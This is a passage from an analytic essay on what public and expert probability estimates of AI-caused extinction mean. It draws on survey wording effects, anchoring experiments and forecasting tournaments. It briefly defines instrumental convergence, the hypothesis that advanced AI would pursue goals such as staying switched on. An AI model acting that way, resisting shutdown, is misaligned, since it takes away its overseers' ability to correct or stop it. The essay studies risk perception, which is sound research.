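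An interviewer who presses for a p(doom) and a guest who replies in words are therefore behaving as most people would. The students said words were easier and more natural, and numbers more precise. They generally preferred to give words unless they had solid evidence or the occasion was important enough to justify the effort of giving a number. Listeners may therefore assume that someone who names a percentage has solid evidence. Teigen notes that numbers suggest measurement and calculation. When Hinton calls his figure a "wild guess", he may be trying to correct that impression.

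People disagree about what probability words mean, but they make decisions almost as well with words as with numbers. In a 1988 experiment by Budescu and colleagues, people bid for gambles whose odds appeared as a number, a picture or a phrase the bidder had supplied earlier. They won only 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numbers than with words. The bidders were reading their own phrases, so they could not misunderstand someone else's, but later experiments with separate forecasters and decision-makers mostly gave similar results. Wallsten and Budescu explain that a person who has to act narrows a vague phrase to a value near the centre of its range, so the errors tend to cancel out over many gambles, though they would not for someone who hears one phrase about one catastrophe.

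Whether a probability was given in words or numbers did affect what people paid attention to. When they ranked gambles in which larger prizes were less likely, they gave more weight to the odds if these were given in numbers, and more weight to the prizes if the odds were given in words. Perhaps listeners who hear "10%" argue about the chance of extinction, while those who hear "a serious possibility" think about extinction itself.

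Words can also reveal feelings that numbers miss. In "Measuring psychological uncertainty" (1996), Windschitl and Wells found that verbal answers about uncertainty predicted people's intentions better than numerical answers did. They concluded that asking for a number makes people reason deliberately and apply rules, while words leave more room for intuition. This does not show that verbal answers are more accurate, or that they better predict what people actually do.

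*Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood* (Windschitl, 2003) describes an experiment in which everyone read that 12% of women had a certain disease. Some read that 4% of men had it, and others that 20% did. People who read the lower figure for men saw women as more vulnerable. Windschitl argues that people can have both a belief about an event's true probability and a gut-level sense of how likely it is. A nervous passenger may know that flying is safer than driving and still feel in more danger on a plane.

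*The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?* (Windschitl and Weber, 1999) found that how typical an event is of its setting can affect how certain it seems, even when people's beliefs about how common it is stay the same. A 10% risk of extinction may therefore feel larger to someone who has spent years imagining ways for AI to cause it than to someone who knows the idea only from films, even if both accept the number.

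Windschitl proposed asking people for both the probability they believe and the one they feel. If Hinton's interviewers had done so, what he meant by "just gut" might be clearer.

### "Non-zero", "pretty high" and "high risk"

Participants in these experiments judged spinners, illnesses, oil prices and basketball games. Researchers have rarely tested what listeners understand when a public figure talks about human extinction, so applying the results to AI is an inference.

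Hassabis told Fridman that the risk was "definitely non-zero". Literally, this means only that catastrophe is possible, and Kent reports that statisticians sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability". Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate. Hassabis had just said that nobody could put a precise number on the risk, so he was using "non-zero" much as Kent wanted analysts to use "possible". But Kent also observed that in conversation "possible" often means a low probability, below 20, 30 or 40%. Some listeners will likewise take "non-zero" to mean a low probability that Hassabis chose not to state.

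"Non-zero" contains a negative but directs attention to the catastrophe happening, because it rules out zero risk. In the experiments, people chose words with a positive direction when they thought someone else's estimate was too low, and a negative direction when they thought it was too high. Hassabis's "non-zero" and "non-negligible" therefore sound like replies to people who dismiss the danger. We can infer from them that he would want such people to raise their estimates, but not by how much.

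Pichai's "pretty high" is harder to interpret, because people have very different standards for a high risk. On Calman's scale, any medical risk above 1% is high, but students and doctors, when asked, put "high risk" at around 40 to 50% and "low risk" at 5 to 10%. Pichai meant a risk close to 50% if he was using the phrase as they did, but he could have meant 1% or even less if he was judging by what he would accept for the whole of humanity.

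Teigen points out that "high risk" can also refer to how bad the outcome is. Extinction is so severe that someone who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance could sincerely call it a high risk. Christiano used the phrase in Toronto for an AI takeover within three years, but he also gave figures, so his audience did not have to rely on the phrase alone.

Many warnings contain no probability, only "can" or "could". In one of Teigen's studies, people explaining why mountain climbing or alcohol was risky mentioned probability in fewer than 15% of cases. Mostly they said what could happen, for example that a climber "can fall and be killed". In another study, participants saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and completed the sentence "The battery can last for ... hours". Many chose a time near the top of the range, which few batteries had reached. Someone who says AI "could kill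 us all" may similarly be describing the worst outcome they consider possible.

People sometimes call an outcome "likely" even when its probability is well below 50%. Teigen and colleagues showed participants a range of possible costs for a highway. A cost of $100 to 110 million, in the middle of the range, had a 16% chance, and 79% of participants called it likely. Few used the word for the very high or very low costs, although each group also had a 16% chance. A forecaster who considers many possible futures might call an AI takeover "likely" because it seems the most typical of them, while giving it a probability well below 50%.

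### A measurement or a word

People use some numerical phrases only as words for a rough likelihood. Kent includes "a million to one" among the estimates people give lightly and with great confidence. Hardly anyone who says it has considered whether a hundred thousand to one would be more accurate. A casual "10%" could similarly mean "probably not, but take it seriously".

A few findings suggest that people do use percentages this way. Windschitl cites research in which some respondents seem to have treated a probability scale as a scale of concern. Such a person might give 60% to a hazard she thinks is improbable because it worries her more than other hazards do. Two other studies that Wallsten and Budescu review found that numbers, like words, have imprecise meanings that vary with context.

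Listeners don't always take a number as exact. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which people read about a plan that would affect a stated number of the 600 people at risk in a war-torn region. For example, some read that it would save 200. When asked what the number meant, 64% of participants said "at least" that many, 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". When the text also said what would happen to everyone else, only 24% chose "at least" and 59% chose "exactly". In a similar problem about a disease, Mandel told people that there were only 200 vaccines, and 71% took "200 people will be saved" to mean at most 200.

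These numbers counted people, but listeners may treat percentages similarly. Someone who hears "there's a 10% chance AI kills us all" might understand 10% as a minimum, especially if the speaker seems to be holding back. They probably wouldn't imagine a much higher figure, because people expect a speaker with a far larger value in mind to state a higher minimum, as Teigen explains. The other common reading is "about 10%", which linguists would expect for a round number. Amodei's 25% may sound more exact because he also accounted for the other 75%, much as Mandel's fuller descriptions accounted for all 600 people.

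A number can work as a measurement only if it refers to something definite. Wallsten and Budescu point out that a forecaster can sensibly say there is "a good chance" that the temperature will exceed 75°F at noon, which is a vague probability of a precise event. Giving a 70% chance that noon will be "warm" makes much less sense, because the probability is more precise than the event. A p(doom) of 10% has the same fault if the speaker hasn't decided what counts as doom, though "about 10%" is easier to defend. Philip Tetlock meets this objection by insisting that forecasters define their events.

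Percentages still have advantages over words. In the 1988 experiment, people generally used each number for a narrower range of spinners than each word. Percentages also have a clear order, since 10% is less than 20%, whereas EFSA reports that readers of climate statements sometimes reversed the intended order of the phrases. And a listener can show that a speaker is being inconsistent if they give extinction a higher percentage than catastrophe of any kind, but not if they call extinction "a serious possibility" and catastrophe "a real possibility".

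A casual "10%" therefore seems to be more like an unusually precise word than a measurement. Its meaning depends on the speaker's habits, the listener's expectations and the event each has in mind, and speakers can use it to express concern as well as probability. But unless the speaker is using it purely as a figure of speech, listeners can infer that he thinks a catastrophe is less likely than not. The members of Kent's board could not tell from "serious possibility" whether their colleagues thought an event was more or less likely than not.

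## Experiments that change the question and compare the answers

Researchers can't rerun an interview with a different question, but they can give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible.

Suppose a researcher asks a hundred householders for the chance that their old boilers will break down this winter, and asks another hundred for the chance that theirs will keep working all winter. If everyone thinks a breakdown is 20% likely, the first group should say 20% and the second 80%. If the second group says 50% instead, many of the householders can't have had a settled belief, because both questions are about the same event.

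These experiments work only if the change to the question shouldn't affect the answer. Adding "if there is a hard frost" changes the condition, so people should change their answers. Small differences between answers are also compatible with an imprecise credence, and people may repeat an answer only because they remember it.

### Three versions of the extinction question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

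| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median answer to the question about human inability to control AI was twice the median answer to the broader question. Yet an AI system that people can't control is an AI advance, so any extinction that counts under the narrower question also counts under the broader one. Someone who answered 5% to the broader question and 10% to the narrower one would be giving incoherent probabilities.

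No respondent saw both versions, so the survey can't show that any individual made that mistake. But if everyone would have answered the two questions consistently, the control version should have had the higher average only by chance. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had also found medians of 5% and 10%, with about 150 people in each group. So some researchers would probably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions. Others may have read the control question as asking how likely extinction is *if* people can't control AI, and they could consistently give a higher number.

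The medians make the difference look bigger than it was. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%. The share of researchers who gave 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions, and the highest share must belong to the control version, since its median is 10%. The change of wording therefore doubled the median while changing this share by about ten percentage points or less.

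The hundred-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within a hundred years, or they may have ignored the limit.

### Why naming a cause can raise a probability

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in "Support Theory" (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings to mind possibilities they would otherwise overlook. They asked students about causes of death in the United States. One group put natural causes at 58% on average. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately and gave them 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Psychologists call this effect unpacking.

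Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found something similar among professional forecasters at a congress in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, although the second event is a special case of the first. An invasion gives a reason for the break and so makes it easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may have had the same effect on Grace and colleagues' respondents, because it gives a way that extinction could happen.

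A podcast host who asks about death from "an engineered pandemic, a war or a takeover by AI" may therefore hear a higher figure than one who asks whether AI will kill everyone. A guest who would have answered 5% to the second question would answer about 6% to the first if she responded as the students did, and about 17% if she responded as the forecasters did.

Mentioning the alternatives lowers the estimates. Grace and colleagues also asked nearly all their respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with about 16.5% across the three extinction questions.

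Extremely bad outcomes include extinction, so they should have received the higher number, not the lower one. Almost the same people answered both kinds of question, so chance differences between groups can't explain this, and some individuals must have given extinction the higher number. A few may have had a reason, such as thinking that AI could destroy humanity before it can do every task, or that losing power to AI needn't be extremely bad. But people who also have to assign points to good outcomes have fewer left for bad ones, and that probably lowered the highest answers most. The median was 5% for extremely bad outcomes and for two of the three extinction questions.

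### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. Its research director describes the experiment in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute first asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. It then showed the same people about ten known probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

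| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Among eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. Someone who gives both answers can hardly be reporting a single belief, even an imprecise one, about the size of the risk.

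The medians don't show that everyone moved this far. If 55 out of 100 people switched to tiny numbers and 45 kept their old answers, the median would fall just as far. The institute also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, and Karger reports that several people were choosing the lowest number on it. He thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case they have an opinion about AI, but neither "2%" nor "1 in 30 million" measures it, because both may mean "about as unlikely as anything you have mentioned".

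A spoken "5%" from someone who rarely thinks about small probabilities could mean much the same. A listener can infer that she considers extinction unlikely and won't call it impossible, but can't infer that she would reject one in a million. An interviewer could check by asking whether AI is more likely to wipe out humanity this century than lightning is to kill a given person during their lifetime. If she says it is less likely, she has put the risk below the lightning figure of 1 in 300,000, at least 15,000 times smaller than the 5% she just gave.

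As Karger remembers it, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about whether AI would cause extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant 0%, she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Karger takes this as a sign that very smart people can misjudge low probabilities. Khan may also have been comparing herself with people in technology who say 20% or 50%, which would make 15% sound optimistic.

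Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he mentioned the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around one in 50,000, so the example helped. For extinction, there is no right answer to check against, so the experiment can't show whether the percentages or the odds are closer to the truth. Karger expects reference examples to improve most people's estimates of small probabilities, but says researchers don't yet know.

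Surveys that use percentages don't agree with each other either. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports that in an earlier survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the Forecasting Research Institute's 2%. The two surveys questioned different people, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

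### When a number comes first

The lightning example may have acted as an anchor, pulling people's answers towards it. "Judgment under Uncertainty" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment on anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number moved the median estimate by 20 points, or about 36% of that difference.

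Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a later version of the experiment for "Investigating Variation in Replicability" (2014), with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Participants estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was clearly too low or too high. The anchoring effects were strong, and larger than in the original study.

If anchoring affected p(doom) as much as it affected estimates about African countries, a host who mentioned 40% would get an answer about 13 points higher than a host who mentioned 5%. Fridman told Pichai his own estimate was 10%, but Pichai gave no number, so we can't use that exchange to check for the effect. Guests may also have an anchor before the interview starts, since anyone who follows AI has read Hinton's 10 to 20% many times and may start from it without noticing.

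People whose answers are anchored can still have beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman's participants started from the number they were given, 10 or 65, and moved towards something they found plausible, though most stopped too early. Someone whose answer varies between 12% and 25% depending on the host probably has a vague belief that catastrophe is a real risk but less likely than not.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

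In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at a Harvard University event that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions for about 50 minutes, first from the moderator, Greg Kestin, and then from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

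Kestin and Soares adapted a question from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven ranges to choose from instead of asking for a number. Before the talk, the median answer was already "40–60%", compared with 5% among the AI researchers.

People who go to a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried than most, and the added condition should raise anyone's answer. The scale may also have raised the answers. The bottom range was "under 5%", five of the seven ranges started at 20% or higher, and the middle one was labelled "roughly a coin flip". An attendee with no clear opinion might well have ticked the middle one. But everyone used the same scale, so we can't tell from the study how much it affected the answers.

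After the event, 54 of the 89 people chose the same range as before, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median rose to "60–80%".

| Familiarity with the arguments, by their own account | People | Same range | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 52% | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

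About an hour of hearing new arguments moved most of the newcomers to a higher range, which suggests that their first answers rested on very little. It doesn't show that they lacked a belief, because a credence should respond to evidence. People who already knew the arguments had less reason to change their minds.

Attendees could also have repeated their answers because they remembered what they had ticked an hour earlier. The ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide, so someone could move from 42% to 58% and still tick the same range. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, though the survey was anonymous. Soares also had a stake in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

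### What familiarity goes with

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at familiarity among 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in AI. Despite the title, he measured opinions by how strongly people agreed with nine statements and did not ask for a probability. He also asked how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In his table, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which the table contradicts.)

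Those who knew the least about such ideas were the least concerned. Safety researchers mostly rejected the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

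People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always switch it off and that the risks are overstated. Field describes this as one of two opposing outlooks, the other being that AI will be an agent people can't control. This pattern is evidence of real opinions, since answers made up separately for each statement wouldn't show it. However, a general liking or dislike for AI could also produce it.

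Even so, agreement depended on the statement. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve concern, but a journalist could describe the people who gave them as worried or dismissive depending on which statement she quoted.

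AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey of AI researchers, reports in its *FAQ* that researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as the median for all respondents. The "very little" option came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". AI Impacts uses the result to argue that people with a special interest in the danger did not inflate the survey's median, and the result does support that. But it also shows that researchers will give the usual number after little or no prior thought. They may have formed a belief while answering, or 5% may be what people tend to write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

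### Whether experts are steadier

Hinton, Christiano and Hubinger have thought about AI risk for years, so a change of wording should affect them less than a college graduate answering an online survey. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and training with numbers might protect them from an effect as large as the one the Forecasting Research Institute found. They also observe that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and so seem unlikely to lower their estimates to one in millions after reading a few examples.

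Experts' answers also depended on the wording when Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would overtake people. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. Some researchers may have considered physical work, or how long employers would take to adopt the machines, only when asked about occupations.

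Another difference in the survey's answers is harder to explain away. Half the researchers named the year by which they would give machines a 50% chance of doing every task. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, from which Grace and colleagues calculated when the chance would reach 50%. That year was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, although both questions should measure the same belief.

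Experts in other fields are also prone to anchoring. In a 1987 experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents inspected a house and estimated its value after reading an information pack with a high or a low asking price. Kahneman later calculated that the asking price moved the agents' estimates by 41% of the difference between the two prices, compared with 48% for business students. The agents denied that the price had influenced them.

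Some evidence suggests that people who have studied the risk keep their views over time. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, and neither group changed the other's views much. This doesn't show that participants would give the same numbers if the question were asked in another format, and in September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the reference examples on either group.

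The medians in Grace and colleagues' survey were the same in 2022 and 2023, but we can learn little about individuals from that. If a researcher asked a thousand new people every year to pick a number from 1 to 10, the median would hardly change, even though the numbers wouldn't reflect any beliefs.

The effect would matter for experts even if it were much weaker. If reference examples lowered their estimates by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the 600,000 found among the public, a specialist's 5% would become about 1 in 12,000. Christiano's figures seem much steadier than that. He might give 66% one day and 33% another, which differ by a factor of only about four in odds.

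## What considered probabilities look like in forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-wrote *Superforecasting*, noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock spent two decades collecting tens of thousands of predictions from 284 specialists, and found that many did little better than chance.

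Nobody can check most everyday predictions. Harford invents a pundit who warns that the economy of Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis". The pundit hasn't said what counts as a crisis or when "soon" ends, so nobody can prove him wrong. To avoid this, Tetlock tied each forecast to something measurable and set a deadline. Forecasters in his tournaments also have to give a number, which the organisers score once they know the outcome.

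Public figures for AI catastrophe meet some of these requirements and miss others.

| Figure | Event | Deadline | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | None |
| Hinton, July 2025 | "Something catastrophic" | 20 years | About 20% | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | All humans dead | Ten years | Over 10%, with no upper limit | None |
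| A tournament question from 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | End of 2100 | One number per forecaster | Indirect only |

Hubinger comes closest, but he was writing a post and had time to choose his words. An interviewer could fill the first three columns for a guest by asking two more questions. The last column is harder to fill, even in a tournament.

### Scoring one forecast

Tournaments often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by July 2025. The institute reports that superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

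| Forecast | Score, since it happened | Score if it hadn't happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better, so someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have beaten both groups. A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a true chance of 2.3% still happens about one time in 43. Over a hundred questions, though, a person who always says 50% scores 0.25, and anyone who knows something about the subject should do better.

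Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 20% likely. If she says 20%, her expected score is 0.16. It worsens to 0.17 if she says 10% and to 0.25 if she says 50%. No answer has a better expected score than the one she believes, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Interview guests aren't scored this way, so one who believes 30% can say 10% without getting a worse score.

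The rule fails with extinction for the same reason a bet does, since nobody would be left to pay the forecaster. The only penalty she can face is for giving a high number when people survive, so she can avoid any penalty by saying 0%, whatever she believes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute, which Tetlock helped to found, made the most thorough attempt so far to get considered probabilities of human extinction. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast dozens of shorter-term questions as well as the long-term ones. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

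Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and settled on their last forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* mentions bonus payments for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

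| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the figures for AI catastrophe. The experts' 3% in the last row comes from the AI specialists, while people who study existential risk in general gave 4.75%. The medians are consistent with each other, with extinction below catastrophe and AI below all causes. But individuals disagreed widely, and Shendruk reports that in nearly every group the answers for extinction by AI ran from 0% to about 75%.

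Experts and superforecasters also disagreed more about AI than about any other topic, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The institute had offered money for persuading others, but it says few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave some mundane reasons. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for feedback. By then he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. He found other people's notes hasty and hard to read, and most of his dozen teammates used anonymous usernames. Another participant kept wanting to set up a call. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final medians also depend on who had the patience to stay.

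Karger and colleagues also consider whether participants did not move closer together because they were looking for support for what they already thought rather than carefully weighing each other's evidence. This would be especially likely on questions where a wrong forecast would never embarrass them. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

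A figure that holds through four months of argument is at least stable, and these forecasters did not make theirs up on the spot. But a credence should also respond to evidence. The arguments may have contained little that either side hadn't already heard, or both sides may have been stubborn.

In spring 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. Again, neither group moved far. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including major declines in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about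 how soon, and how badly, things would go wrong.

### Predicting the other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and nobody knows which earlier events could serve as proxies for the final outcome. Reciprocal scoring gets around the delay by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say about the event.

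Suppose the organisers divide people into two groups and ask each member of the first to predict the second group's median answer. If one member predicts 4% and the median is 1%, she is off by three percentage points, and the organisers can work out her payment the same day. If she expects the second group to study the evidence carefully, her best prediction is the answer she thinks careful study would lead to.

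Like the stock market as Keynes saw it, this scoring method has the weakness of rewarding people for predicting what others think. A specialist who believes the risk is 20%, and knows that most forecasters think it is 1%, scores best by answering 1%. Her reasons for 20% may be excellent, but they won't help her score unless the others share them. If everyone in both groups makes the same mistake, they will all score well.

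The 2022 tournament avoided part of this problem by asking people separately for their own forecast and for their prediction of other people's. The best predictors of others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. People who predict others well tend to be more accurate on ordinary short-term questions. That would favor the low estimates if it also held for forecasts about 2100, but nobody knows whether it does. A simpler explanation for the result is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone whose view is close to the group's median will predict it well without trying. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

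### Newer forecasts, by people and by machines

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public every few weeks or months. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' answers under slow progress, where AI is still an assistant to human workers in 2030, and under rapid progress, where by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

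In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which the forecasters are AI models. Tetlock is also involved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four leading models from different families search the web, then submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources. The institute publishes the median of the four forecasts and repeats the exercise weekly.

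| AI catastrophe by | LEAP experts, overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12.3% |

Unlike a single p(doom), this table gives separate figures for different deadlines and for slow and rapid AI progress. The figures rise as the deadline gets later. An overall probability is an average of conditional ones, so the experts' overall figure should lie between their figures for slow and rapid progress, and in every row it does. Two experts who gave 1% and 5% for 2050 might disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

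The AIRO column is less precise than a figure like 12.3% suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford, writing within a couple of weeks of the launch, put the 2050 figure at under 5%, perhaps because a weekly update had already changed it. These figures are also outputs of AI models, so they don't measure what any person believes.

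AIRO also covers smaller disasters, including some whose outcomes will probably be known within a few years. Harford thinks we may learn something about the larger risks from these. Someone could at least use them to score the forecasters. Few people would trust a forecaster's extinction estimates if their predictions of thousand-death accidents were poor, though good predictions of those accidents wouldn't guarantee good predictions of extinction.

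Forecasts vary greatly with the size of the disaster. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. The experts gave a 2% chance to the catastrophe in the table by the same deadline. Two guests who say "60%" and "2%" could therefore both be expressing the median expert's opinion, but about different disasters.

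### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much-quoted survey, uses a definition of catastrophe that lies between these two. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered anonymously over three rounds, gave their reasons, and could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The final answers are therefore probably closer to all-things-considered views than to independent impressions.

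The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that organisations and governments take no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical precautions are in place, they still put five risks above 10%.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold. Scribner printed a chart of the results in an article on how AI could kill us all, where a reader might easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of extinction.

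The format may also have raised the numbers. MIT FutureTech explains that each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea might give each level 20 points, which would put catastrophe at 20%, almost exactly the figure for the top risk. The experts weren't all just doing that, since their average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and an even spread would give 3. But because the published figures are averages rather than medians, a few even spreads would have been enough to raise the figure for catastrophe.

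The survey doesn't give an overall probability that AI causes at least one such catastrophe, and one can't be calculated from its figures. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if they were independent, but 10% if they were all descriptions of the same disaster. Saeri and colleagues say the categories overlap in practice.

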